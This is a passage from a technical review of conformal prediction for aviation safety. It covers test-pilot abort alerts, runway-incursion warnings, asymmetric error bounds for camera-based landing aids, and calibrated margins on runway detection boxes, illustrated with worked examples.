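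The threshold depends only on dangerous cases, so the guarantee can hold even if danger is more or less frequent in use than in calibration. An engineer can therefore fill the calibration set with simulated emergencies, provided they resemble the ones that will occur. However, the guarantee covers one dangerous case at a time, and misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for a driver who is unlikely to face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, and the same concern would apply to an airline.

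In the driver-alert tests, 50 to 70 dangerous examples were enough to keep misses within the bound, with false alarms well below 1%. Another test used the alert to predict failed grasps by a robot. With the bound on misses set at 5%, the alert missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With the bound at 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%.

Replacing the grasping score with random numbers left misses within the bound but raised false alarms to between 90% and 95%. A random score can't distinguish failures from successes, so the system has to raise an alert on about 95% of all grasps to catch 95% of the failures.

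### An abort alert for test pilots

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres to find out how an aircraft behaves, so some of its properties are still uncertain when they take off. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed an alert that would prompt the pilot to abort. They tested it only in simulation, using a linear model of sideways motion from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. In each run, the simulated pilot commands the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way. The model's parameters vary at random from run to run, and a run counts as unsafe once the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

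Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor does three things:

1. **Predict.** It takes six quantities (sideslip angle, roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration, and the aileron and rudder positions) at the last three time steps. A linear formula, fitted by least squares to safe runs, turns these 18 numbers into a prediction of the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
2. **Score.** It compares this prediction y with stored examples from safe runs and from 50 unsafe ones. The unsafe examples are the predictions made 0.25 seconds before each failure. The score is s(y) = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe example) − (squared distance to the nearest safe example), so a low score means that y looks like the lead-up to a failure.
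3. **Compare.** It raises an alert if s(y) is at or below a threshold.

To find the threshold, the team scored each of the 50 unsafe examples against the other 49 and the safe examples, and took the ⌈51(1−ε)⌉th smallest score, which is the 46th smallest at ε = 10%. The same 50 runs therefore serve both as stored examples and for calibration, which split conformal prediction doesn't allow. An earlier paper on robots, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), proved that the guarantee still holds for nearest-neighbour scores of this kind.

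They also proved that the miss guarantee covers a whole run, however many times the monitor checks. This holds because the monitor is calibrated on the moment just before failure, and checks at other moments can only add alerts. But more checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If each of 40 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of safe runs would set off an alert.

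The pilot could also watch the conformal p-value, a continuous measure of risk. It is the smallest miss level at which the monitor would not raise an alarm, so it rises as the situation becomes more like past failures.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 new unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 runs. A miss was an unsafe run with no alert by 0.25 seconds before failure. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε at every level they tried. They compared the monitor with four alternatives, all calibrated in the same way:

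- Their monitor raised fewer false alarms than one without the prediction step and one that replaced it with principal component analysis.
- It also did better than a simple rule that raises an alert when the current sideways acceleration gets too high.
- It did worse than the same simple rule applied to the predicted acceleration.

The best-performing rule uses the known 0.5 g limit, whereas the nearest-neighbour score relies on examples to identify danger. That score could still be useful when the monitor can't check the limit in flight, for example if danger depends on a slow calculation of structural loads. Feldman and colleagues suggest this use but haven't tested it. On this manoeuvre, the conformal threshold and the linear prediction are valuable, but the nearest-neighbour step isn't needed.

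With 50 unsafe runs, a monitor can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%, unless it alerts all the time. Luo and colleagues show that adding randomness helps only a little, because to guarantee a 1% miss rate, any rule based on the order of the scores must still alert on at least 49% of safe runs. More unsafe runs would solve this, and a simulator can produce them easily.

The guaranteed warning time is harder to accept. People typically take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to press a button when an expected light comes on. With the guaranteed 0.25 seconds, a pilot could notice the alert but would have almost no time to move the controls, and the aircraft also needs time to respond. Some alerts will come earlier, but the guarantee doesn't cover how much earlier. An automatic abort could make better use of the interval. A longer warning would help a pilot, but it would require predicting further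 ahead, which is less accurate and would probably cause more false alarms at the same miss level. The study tests only 0.25 seconds, and its simulated pilot never reacts to the alert.

In this model, an aircraft with given parameters always follows the same path during the manoeuvre, so on one real aircraft the alert either works every time or fails every time. A miss level of 5% therefore means that the alert would fail for 5% of the unsafe aircraft that the assumed range of parameters could produce. This figure depends heavily on whether that range is realistic.

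### Ground vehicles near the runway

A landing aircraft can also be in danger from someone else's movements. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, describe a warning for the case where a ground vehicle may enter the runway. Their method forecasts the vehicle's motion in four steps:

1. A neural network predicts the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate for the next three seconds, along with a measure of its own uncertainty.
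2. A regression model, updated during operation, converts that uncertainty into a range of likely errors.
3. A calibration rule stretches the range after every miss and shrinks it after every hit. At a miss level of 5%, a miss raises the stretch setting by 0.95 units and a hit lowers it by 0.05, so the setting stays level when one forecast in 20 misses.
4. A reachability calculation finds every position the vehicle could reach with controls inside the range. If any of these positions is on the runway, the system issues a warning.

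The third step doesn't need exchangeable data, so it can be used even though a vehicle's successive movements depend on one another. But like adaptive conformal inference, it controls only the long-run miss rate. The misses could all fall in the few seconds when a vehicle turns towards the runway, when a warning is most needed. Muthali and colleagues nevertheless state their guarantee as a probability at each moment, given everything observed so far, which control of a long-run average can't establish.

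In tests on 100 scenes from one data set of recorded road traffic, the predicted areas contained the three nearest vehicles between 96.2% and 98.5% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecast went. The target was 95%. The average area grew from 39 square metres at half a second to 3,713 square metres at three seconds, the size of a circle with a radius of 34 metres. With areas that large, a vehicle waiting near the runway could cause a warning without moving towards it.

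For the runway, the method was demonstrated on Boeing data. The published result is an illustration, with no coverage rate and no count of warnings, misses or false alarms. It shows that the software can run on such data, but not how well the warning works.

The three-second horizon is also short for a landing. At 70 metres per second on a standard 3° descent, an aircraft at the 200-foot decision height is about 17 seconds from the ground. A forecast made then would cover less than a fifth of that time. Muthali and colleagues say that many current models can't reliably predict behaviour a minute ahead.

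A bound on a vehicle's forecast path is no help if the camera software never detected the vehicle. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied detection in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, using images from a Boeing aircraft and 12 landing scenarios, each a few minutes long. One network detects objects on or near the runway, and a tracker uses the network's confidence scores to classify each object as real or false. The study made the images brighter or darker and measured how often the system missed objects or reported false ones. To compare designs, it treated a miss rate of up to 45% and a false-positive rate of up to 11% as tolerable. Those limits were chosen for the analysis and are not safety requirements, but they are far looser than the miss levels in the conformal studies.

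### Missed dangers and false alarms

Real runway incursions are rare enough to make false alarms a serious problem. A runway incursion is any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area for landing and take-off. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, finds 29.4 incursions per million take-offs and landings at US airports with control towers in fiscal years 2008 to 2024.

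Suppose a monitor checks one million landings, 29.4 of them involve an incursion, and the monitor catches exactly 95% of those. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates. The 11% false-alarm rate comes from the grasping test, and a random score would produce the 95% false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Missed incursions | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
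| 0.1% | 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 37 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 360 |
| 11% | 1.5 | 110,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 950,000 | 1 in 34,000 |

All four monitors satisfy the same 5% guarantee, but even the best would give crews 36 false alerts for each real one. Each false alert could cause an unnecessary missed approach or lead the crew to ignore the next alert. Most real alerts would be for harmless incursions. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted 1,758 incursions in the 2024 fiscal year, nine of them in the two most severe categories. Collecting the 19 severe cases required for a 5% miss level would take more than two years at that rate, even if every case were recorded in usable form.

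*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot controllers, calibrates its alert threshold on successful runs only. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but does not limit missed failures.

A designer who has examples of both safe and dangerous cases can calculate a threshold for each limit. If low scores indicate danger, the miss limit sets the lowest acceptable threshold and the false-alarm limit sets the highest. If the lowest is below the highest, a threshold between them can meet both limits. If not, the designer has to relax one of the limits or find a better predictor. Safe landings are plentiful, so the false-alarm limit can be much stricter than the miss limit. For example, 9,999 safe landings are enough for a false-alarm limit of 0.01%, or about 100 false alarms per million landings.

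## How should a landing aid bound errors that lean to one side?

A landing aid that reports the runway's position needs a limit on each side of its estimate. In the 19-approach example, the interval extends 0.62° both left and right of the estimate because the score measured the size of the error and ignored its direction. If the runway is nearly always on the same side of the network's estimate, much of the interval on the other side is unnecessary.

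Vilfroy and colleagues studied this problem using data an aircraft collected while landing at several airports. They changed the standard method in three ways. The scores keep the sign of the error, a search decides how to divide the miss level between the two sides, and the limits vary with recorded facts about the conditions in which the data were collected (metadata). On synthetic data, signed scores helped when the errors weren't centred on zero, and the search helped when they were skewed. On the real data, the methods were most useful for runways with a "very long ramp approach", where the angular errors were asymmetric. The abstract gives no coverage rates or widths for these tests.

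### Why approach lights could cause such errors

"Ramp approach" probably refers to the approach lights, since the French term for them is *rampe d'approche*. These lights stand in front of the runway threshold and lead the pilot to it. A patent, *Artificial Neural Network Learning Method and Device for Aircraft Landing Assistance*, describes training a network to recognize both the runway and the "approach light bar" in sensor data. Another patent, *Aircraft Vision System with an Inconsistency Detection System and Corresponding Method* (2025), covers a system that finds a row of lights and then works out which of several possible positions it occupies relative to the runway, so engineers evidently expect some confusion about which lights are which.

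Such confusion would push the errors in one direction. Suppose an aircraft is 3 km from the threshold at a height of 173 metres, and the lights start 900 metres before the threshold. The threshold then appears 3.3° below the horizon and the first lights 4.7° below it. A network that mistakes the first lights for the threshold places the runway 1.4° too low in the image, which makes it seem closer than it is. No similar lights at the same distance beyond the threshold could cause the opposite mistake. From 10 km away on the same descent path, the error would be only 0.3°. This confusion is a possible cause of the asymmetry that Vilfroy and colleagues observed, but they do not report it as one.

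### One limit for each side

Let V be the signed error, the true angle minus the estimated one. The user divides the miss level α into α₁ for errors below the interval and α₂ for errors above it. With n calibration errors, the limits are:

- **Lower limit L:** the jth smallest error, where j is α₁(n+1) rounded down.
- **Upper limit U:** the kth largest error, where k is α₂(n+1) rounded down.

The system then reports an interval from the estimate plus L to the estimate plus U. The new error is equally likely to take any of n+1 places in the ranking, of which j are below L and k are above U, so the probability of a miss is j/(n+1) on the lower side and k/(n+1) on the upper side. These probabilities are at most α₁ and α₂, and their sum is at most α. Sampson and Chan (2025), in *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions*, give a nearly identical rule and trace the idea to a 2014 paper by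 Linusson, Johansson and Löfström.

Here are 12 invented errors in the vertical angle, in degrees, one from each approach. A positive error means the threshold was higher in the image than the network estimated.

−0.10, −0.05, 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.66, 0.90

Both limits are finite only if j and k are at least 1. With 12 errors, this requires a miss level α of at least 2/13, or about 15.4%. The table uses α = 25%.

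| Method | Interval around the estimate | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.48° to +0.48° | 0.96° | 76.9% |
| Signed, 12.5% on each side | −0.10° to +0.90° | 1.00° | 84.6% |
| Signed, 8% below and 17% above | −0.10° to +0.66° | 0.76° | 76.9% |
| Signed, 17% below and 8% above | −0.05° to +0.90° | 0.95° | 76.9% |

The signed interval in the third row is about a fifth narrower than the symmetric interval at the same coverage. If the network puts the threshold 3.60° below the horizon, the signed interval runs from 2.94° to 3.70° below, and the symmetric one from 3.12° to 4.08°. The symmetric interval includes angles far from any that the 12 errors would give.

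The equal split is slightly wider than the symmetric interval because of rounding. It allows 12.5% of 13 places on each side, or 1.625, which rounds down to 1. So it uses only two of the three places that a 25% miss level allows.

Signed scores also guarantee coverage on each side separately. With the symmetric interval, both calibration errors outside it are positive, and the theorem would allow all misses to be on that side. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) cites the 2014 work as evidence that symmetric bands have poor coverage when the noise is asymmetric. That can't be true of the overall coverage of split conformal prediction, which is guaranteed for errors of any shape. But asymmetry can make the interval wider and put the misses on one side.

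### Searching for the best split

Vilfroy and colleagues find the split with a line search over α₁ alone, because α₂ is always α − α₁. The search calculates the width U − L for each value of α₁ it tries, and keeps the split with the smallest width.

With a finite calibration set, the only splits worth trying are j = 1, 2, …, m−1 with k = m−j, where m is α(n+1) rounded down. That gives two candidates in the 12-error example, and 49 with 999 calibration cases at a 5% miss level. If the errors have a smooth distribution with a single peak, the best interval usually ends at two points where errors are equally common. If errors were more common at one end, moving both ends slightly in that direction would cover the same share with less width.

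Setting the upper and lower bounds separately can make the interval considerably narrower. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, and the estimate is correct on average. With plentiful calibration data, the 95% interval is 3.99 standard deviations wide with symmetric scores, 3.66 when the 5% miss rate is split equally between the two sides, and 3.00 with the best split.

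However, the split that gives the narrowest interval puts all 5% of the allowed misses on the side with the long tail, where the largest errors are. If those errors come from mistaking approach lights for the threshold, that side is also the more dangerous one, because an aircraft following the estimate would land short of the runway. A designer may prefer to set a strict limit for that side first. With 1% on the long-tailed side and 4% on the other, the interval is 4.56 standard deviations wide, about 50% wider than the narrowest one. A finite limit at 1% also needs at least 99 calibration cases, compared with 39 for an equal split of the 5% and 19 for the symmetric method.

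### Why the search needs its own data

The proof assumes that α₁ and α₂ were fixed before the calibration errors were seen. Searching for them on those same errors breaks this assumption, because the search favours splits that happen to look narrow in this sample. *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (2025) warns of such a selection effect whenever a method uses data to choose its settings.

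The loss of coverage can be calculated exactly for the 12-error case. Suppose errors are equally likely anywhere within some range, so that neither split is better. The 12 errors divide the range into 13 gaps, each covering 1/13 of it on average. The interval for either split spans ten gaps, so a split fixed in advance covers 10/13 of the range on average, or 76.9%. The two intervals share nine gaps, and each has one more of its own. Choosing the narrower interval keeps the smaller of those two gaps, which on average is half the usual size. Average coverage therefore falls to 9.5/13, or 73.1%, which is below the 75% target.

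The loss of coverage shrinks as the calibration set grows. For the same kind of errors and a 95% target, the search reduces coverage to 93.8% with 99 calibration cases and to 94.3% with 999. Coverage should fall less when errors are strongly skewed, since one split is then clearly best and most samples would lead to the same choice. But a user can't know the size of the loss without knowing the error distribution, and the method is appealing because it doesn't require that knowledge.

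The simplest remedy is to choose the split on one batch of flights and set the limits on another, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with their weights. Sampson and Chan similarly estimate the shape of the error distribution from training data, use it to choose the smallest region, and then calibrate on separate data. If errors form two clusters, the region can consist of two separate intervals. For a landing aid that sometimes confuses the lights with the threshold, the region could include one interval around the estimate and another 1.4° above it, but not the space between them.

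Another remedy is to combine both sides into a single score. Gerchinovitz (2024), in *Conformal prediction for object detection*, notes that the classical guarantees apply when one adjustable number controls the uncertainty, and treats tuning two as a further problem. Suppose earlier flights suggest that positive errors tend to be six times as large as negative ones. The score could then be the size of a negative error, or one sixth of a positive one. For the 12 errors above, the tenth smallest score is 0.10, which gives an interval from −0.10° to +0.60°, 0.70° wide, with the full 76.9% coverage. Using a single score avoids rounding twice and brings the minimum for a 5% miss level back to 19 cases, but it no longer guarantees a separate limit on misses for each side.

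### When signed scores help and when they cost width

Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias*, analysed the case where every prediction is off by the same amount b. This shifts all signed errors equally, so L and U move together and the distance between them stays the same. A symmetric interval must widen in both directions to cover errors on one side, and Cheung and colleagues prove that its width can grow by up to 2|b|.

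If a tilted camera raised all 12 errors by 0.30°, the symmetric interval would widen by the full 2|b|, from 0.96° to 1.56°, while the best signed interval would still be 0.76° wide. If the tilt lowered them by 0.30° instead, it would cancel most of the existing lean, and the symmetric interval would shrink to 0.72°, slightly narrower than the signed one.

Cheung and colleagues also state that signed intervals are guaranteed to be narrower than symmetric ones if 2|b| is at least the amount by which they are wider without bias. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it treats 2|b| as the amount by which bias widens the symmetric interval, when it is only the maximum. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with 59 calibration cases and α = 5%. Rounding raises the coverage of the equal-split signed interval to 96.7%, and without bias it is about 4.26 standard deviations wide, compared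 with 3.92 for the symmetric interval. The stated condition implies that the signed interval is narrower once the bias exceeds 0.17 standard deviations. But the symmetric interval widens slowly at first, so the two widths are equal only at a bias of about 0.43 standard deviations.

For larger biases, the signed interval is narrower than the symmetric one, as Cheung and colleagues concluded. At a bias of one standard deviation and with plentiful data, the symmetric interval is 5.3 standard deviations wide and the signed one is 3.9. They also ran simulations with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, using noise that was skewed left, skewed right or unskewed. As they varied the bias from −2 to 2, the signed widths stayed constant and the symmetric widths stayed below the predicted maximum.

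Engineers can often correct a constant bias directly. If they raised every estimate in the 12-error example by 0.28°, a symmetric interval would have the same limits as the best signed one. Cheung and colleagues propose finding such a correction by shifting the predictions until the symmetric interval is as narrow as possible. They choose the shift on the calibration set, so their method has the same selection problem as the search for α₁. Neither a correction nor signed scores can help with a bias that first appears after calibration, for example if someone knocks the camera.

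Signed scores are therefore most useful when the errors are strongly skewed or biased and there are enough calibration cases to make rounding unimportant. When the errors are only slightly asymmetric, a symmetric interval is often good enough. In simulations, *Efficient and minimal length parametric conformal prediction regions* (2019) found that intervals based on absolute errors performed well under small departures from symmetry and poorly under large ones. As a compromise, *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* adds a penalty for asymmetry and sets its strength from the data, so that the interval is only as asymmetric as the errors seem to justify.

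### Limits that change with the flight

One pair of limits for all flights can still be wrong for particular runways. If only some runways have long approach lights, the limits will probably be too narrow for those runways and too wide for the rest. Vilfroy and colleagues' metadata extension addresses this with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile of the errors from other variables.

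Ordinary regression estimates an average by minimizing squared errors. Quantile regression charges different prices for guessing too low and too high. To estimate the 90% quantile, it charges nine times as much per degree for a guess that is too low. The total cost is lowest where 90% of the errors are below the guess, because moving the guess in either direction would then cost as much as it saves. An upper limit might have the form

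u = a + b × (distance to the runway) + c × (1 if the runway has long approach lights, otherwise 0).

Distance is a numeric variable, and lighting type is categorical. One regression gives the upper limit and a second gives the lower. A conformal step can then check both limits on new calibration flights and widen or narrow them to reach the chosen coverage.

Vilfroy and colleagues say that this approach maintains coverage "for each metadata value", but the conformal step alone guarantees only marginal coverage. If the regression underestimates the effect of long approach lights, coverage could be too low on runways that have them and higher than necessary on the others. The approach therefore depends heavily on an accurate quantile regression, as Muthali and colleagues point out for their vehicle forecasts.

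Sampson and Chan's data show a small gap of this kind. They predicted people's height from weight and gender, using 2,000 people for training, 2,000 for calibration and 1,107 for testing, and repeated the random split 2,000 times. With a 90% target, coverage was 89.9% overall, but 88.6% for men and 91.1% for women, even though gender was an input to the model. When they also modelled how the size of the errors varied with weight and gender, coverage for men rose only to 88.9%.

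Better quantile estimates reduce such gaps. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) gives more weight in the regression to cases where scores are dense near the quantile, because a small error there changes coverage the most. Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, use an estimated quantile to transform the scores before calibration. This keeps the exact marginal guarantee and improves coverage in particular situations, but doesn't guarantee it in each one.

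For a categorical variable such as the airport, a proof is possible. The simplest way is to calibrate each airport separately, so that the ranking argument applies within each one. With signed scores and a 5% miss level split equally between the two sides, each airport needs at least 39 calibration flights, so ten airports need at least 390. Thousands of images from a few landings at each airport wouldn't be enough, because the images from one landing, like the points on a trajectory, count as only one case. Dividing the flights further by weather or type of lighting multiplies the number needed.

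A numeric variable such as distance is harder to handle, because hardly any two images are taken from exactly the same distance. *SpeedCP* (2025) describes a method by Gibbs and colleagues that gives proved guarantees for flexible classes of conditions by including the new case in the quantile regression. The new case's score is unknown, so the method tries one value after another and fits a new regression to all n+1 cases each time. According to *SpeedCP*, this takes too much computation for large-scale use, although simpler classes of conditions are fast to handle.

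Without a proof, coverage at each metadata value has to be tested on flights that were not used to fit the regression. A quantile regression with a separate term for each airport places about the right share of its training errors inside the limits at every airport, so good coverage on the training flights is not evidence that the limits will hold on new ones. Even a test on separate flights can be imprecise. With 40 test flights at an airport and a true coverage of 95%, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points.

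## Can a bound ensure that the detected box contains the whole runway?

The intervals so far bounded a single number, such as an angle. The first stage of a camera-based landing system instead produces a rectangle around the runway, and later stages use only the part of the image inside it. Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to enlarge this rectangle so that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability.

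### Why the box matters

In the three-stage system, the detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A second network finds the runway's corners in the crop. The software then calculates the aircraft's pose geometrically from the corners' positions in the image and on the ground.

The crop lets the second network work at a higher resolution. The synthetic images in this study measure 2,448 by 2,648 pixels, but the detectors take 640 by 640 inputs, so one detector pixel covers about four image pixels in each direction.

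A crop that is too small can lose corners of the runway. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, and each corner supplies two image coordinates, so the calculation needs at least three corners. On a straight approach with level wings, both near corners lie along the bottom of the runway's outline. If the bottom of the box is a few pixels too high, the crop loses both and only two corners remain. A box that is slightly too narrow on the left loses only the near left corner, leaving three.

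If the crop is too large, the runway fills less of the image that the second network receives. The network then places the corners less precisely, and these errors carry over into the pose estimate.

### Four margins for one box

The method comes from *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, a 2022 paper by de Grancey and colleagues on detecting pedestrians. It compares the predicted box with the true one on each calibration image and computes a nonconformity score for each side:

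- **Left:** predicted left edge − true left edge
- **Top:** predicted top edge − true top edge
- **Right:** true right edge − predicted right edge
- **Bottom:** true bottom edge − predicted bottom edge

Pixel positions start at the top left of the image, so a positive score means the box stops short of the runway's edge on that side. The scores are signed, as in the previous section, but each side needs a limit in only one direction.

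The additive version measures the scores in pixels and moves each side outwards by a fixed number of pixels. The multiplicative version divides the left and right scores by the predicted width, and the top and bottom scores by the predicted height. Its margins are percentages of the predicted width or height, so larger boxes get larger margins.

The box contains the whole runway only if all four sides reach far enough. Zouzou and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction (the union bound), giving each side a miss level of α/4. The margins are then finite only if there are at least 4/α − 1 calibration boxes, or 79 at α = 0.05.

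The table applies the additive margins from one of their detectors to an invented box. All figures are in pixels.

| | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's box | 1,000 | 700 | 1,180 | 820 |
| Margin | 11.8 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Enlarged box | 988.2 | 694.2 | 1,188.9 | 828.5 |
| True runway | 992 | 697 | 1,183 | 825 |

The detector's box falls short on every side, by 3 to 8 pixels, and the enlarged box contains the whole runway.

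A single score for all four sides would avoid dividing α by four. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a study of railway signals, uses the largest of the four shortfalls as the score, which brings the minimum number of calibration boxes back to 1/α − 1. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) instead models how the errors on the four sides depend on one another.

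### Overlap and containment

Detection studies usually measure how well two boxes match by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Zouzou and colleagues also use intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that lies inside the predicted one. This section calls IoU "overlap" and IoA "containment".

In the example above, adding the margins to the detector's box raises overlap from 88% to 91% and containment from 88% to 100%. But for a distant runway that measures 40 by 30 pixels, the same margins enlarge a perfect box to 61 by 44 pixels, which reduces overlap from 100% to 45%.

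High containment is not enough, because a box around the entire image would always contain the runway but make the crop useless. Zouzou and colleagues ask in their conference slides whether a guarantee on containment also implies one on overlap, and this example shows that it doesn't.

They call a detection robust if its overlap reaches a chosen threshold, such as 50%, and its containment is exactly 100%. To score a detector on this basis, they adapt average precision, a standard measure that works as follows:

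1. Sort all detections by the detector's confidence, highest first.
2. Go down the list, counting a detection as correct if its overlap with a true box reaches the threshold.
3. At each point, compute precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all true objects found so far).
4. Plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve.

Conformal average precision changes only the second step, by also requiring a detection to contain the whole true box. The two metrics are usually abbreviated mAP and C-mAP, where "m" stands for the mean over object classes, though the runway is the only class here.

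### The runway images and detectors

The images come from the public data set LARD (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Most are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, with the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway's aiming point. The main task assumes clear daylight and a fully visible runway.

Zouzou and colleagues trained on 11,546 synthetic images and kept another 2,886 for validation. LARD's separate test set has 2,315 images, 103 of them from real landing videos. The researchers used 80% of these (about 1,852 images) for calibration and the other 20% (about 463) to check coverage.

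They tested YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, two small detectors from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. These detectors find objects in a single pass and are fast enough to use on board. On the validation images, both had an average precision of at least 99% at 50% overlap. The miss level was 30%, so the target coverage was 70%.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin (pixels) | mAP before → after | C-mAP before → after |
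|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, additive | 77.06% | 8.76 | 96.88% → 92.67% | 0.77% → 56.86% |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 75.88% | 12.18 | 96.88% → 96.17% | 0.77% → 55.84% |
| YOLOv6, additive | 75.73% | 7.03 | 98.13% → 95.09% | 1.31% → 55.75% |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 73.93% | 9.89 | 98.13% → 96.71% | 1.31% → 52.71% |

### What the scores mean

Before conformal prediction was applied, the detectors almost always found the runway but rarely enclosed it completely. This is expected, because a detector trained for the best fit will put each side slightly too far in about as often as too far out. If the errors on the four sides were independent, only one box in 16 would contain the whole runway.

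The C-mAP scores are lower than the coverage rates because C-mAP counts each failure twice. A box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a wrong detection, which lowers precision, and a missed runway, which lowers recall. If a share p of boxes contain the whole runway, and confidence doesn't predict which ones, precision stays near p, recall ends at p, and the area under the precision-recall curve is about p². Squaring the four coverage rates gives 55% to 59%, within three percentage points of the reported scores. By the same reasoning, the original scores of about 1% mean that roughly one box in ten contained the whole runway.

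All four coverage rates are above the 70% target, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the Bonferroni correction. With a miss level of 7.5% per side, coverage could range from 70%, if no box missed on two sides, to 92.5%, if all the misses fell on the same boxes. If misses on the four sides were independent, coverage would be 73.2%. The observed rates are close to that, so the correction adds little coverage beyond the target here. With 463 images, chance moves a coverage rate by about two percentage points, and more if images of the same runway have similar errors.

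Multiplicative margins are larger on average, but they preserve ordinary precision better because they add most of the extra pixels to large boxes, where they affect overlap little. Additive margins enlarge the boxes around distant runways too much, as in the 40-by-30-pixel example. They may also be too small near the runway, where the box is large and the same percentage error covers more pixels. The study doesn't report coverage by distance, so coverage close to the ground could be much lower than the 77% average.

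Average coverage could also hide failure on real images. These make up 4.4% of the test set, so a random fifth of it would include about 21 of them. If none of their boxes contained the whole runway, coverage would be less than five percentage points lower than if all of them did.

Some boxes miss only a small part of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues also averaged the score over containment thresholds from 80% to 100%, and the enlarged boxes scored 81% to 82%, while the original ones scored 47% to 52%. But a small miss can still be harmful, since losing a strip one pixel high along the bottom can remove both near corners. The union bound allows different miss levels for the four sides as long as they add up to α, so a designer could set stricter levels for the top and bottom.

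### How the margins would grow

A 30% miss level is far too high for operational use. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers 3 nautical miles in about 80 seconds. With one image per second, this miss level allows the box to cut off part of the runway in an average of 24 images per approach. A landing system could discard some bad images if it could detect them, but the margins don't show which images are bad.

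Zouzou and colleagues report results only for α = 0.3. Their code and detectors are public, so others could compute the margins at stricter levels. We can also estimate these margins roughly from the published figures by assuming a shape for the distribution of errors on each side. The table starts from the average additive margin for YOLOv5, 8.8 pixels, and assumes that the errors centre on zero.

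| Miss level | Minimum calibration boxes | Margin, normal errors | Margin, double exponential | Margin, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 5% | 79 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| 1% | 399 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 3,999 | 21 | 35 | 74 |

The last column uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the longest tails of the three distributions. Long tails are plausible here because *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) found that a Student's t distribution best described the errors of predicted key points in everyday images, though the paper did not test the sides of boxes.

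At a 1% miss level, the margin would be between 17 and 34 pixels. Adding 17 pixels to each side of a perfect 180-by-120-pixel box would reduce its overlap with the true box to 65%. Adding 34 pixels would reduce the overlap to 46%, which is too low to count as a correct detection at the 50% threshold. A 0.1% miss level isn't possible with this calibration set, because with 1,852 boxes the margin is finite only for miss levels of about 0.22% or higher.

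A stricter miss level would therefore raise C-mAP at first, as Zouzou and colleagues expect. For small runways, though, the loss of overlap from larger margins would eventually outweigh the gain in containment. More accurate boxes would avoid this trade-off, since the margins depend on the detector's errors.

### Runways that the detector doesn't find

Before calibration, Zouzou and colleagues discard every detection that doesn't overlap sufficiently with a true runway. The 70% guarantee therefore applies only to correct detections, not to cases where the detector finds nothing or draws its box around a taxiway. The railway study and Cyusa Mukama report the same limit for their methods.

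The system can't check this condition during a landing because the runway's true position is unknown. A box around a taxiway would get the same margins as a box around the runway. Discarding poor matches also removes some of the largest errors from calibration, which makes the margins smaller.

At α = 0.3, undetected runways matter little in this study. Average precision can't be much higher than the share of runways found, so the two detectors must have found roughly 97% and 98% of them. At α = 0.01, missed detections would be the larger problem. If the detector missed 2% of runways and the box failed on 1% of the rest, the whole runway would be inside the box in only 97% of images.

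Other detectors miss more runways. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version of YOLOv5 on LARD images from 22 runways. On the 2,212 synthetic test images, it found 78.1% of runways under a stricter requirement of 70% overlap, and it made at least one error on 20.2% of images.

They then added three runtime monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and orientation, basic image properties such as brightness, and the detector's internal values. The monitors reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images, a rate that Dario and colleagues consider too high for safety-critical systems.

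Calibration can include missed runways directly. The simplest way is to give an undetected runway an infinite score, which leaves the margins finite only if such cases are rarer than the miss level allows. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, developed a more flexible method with two steps:

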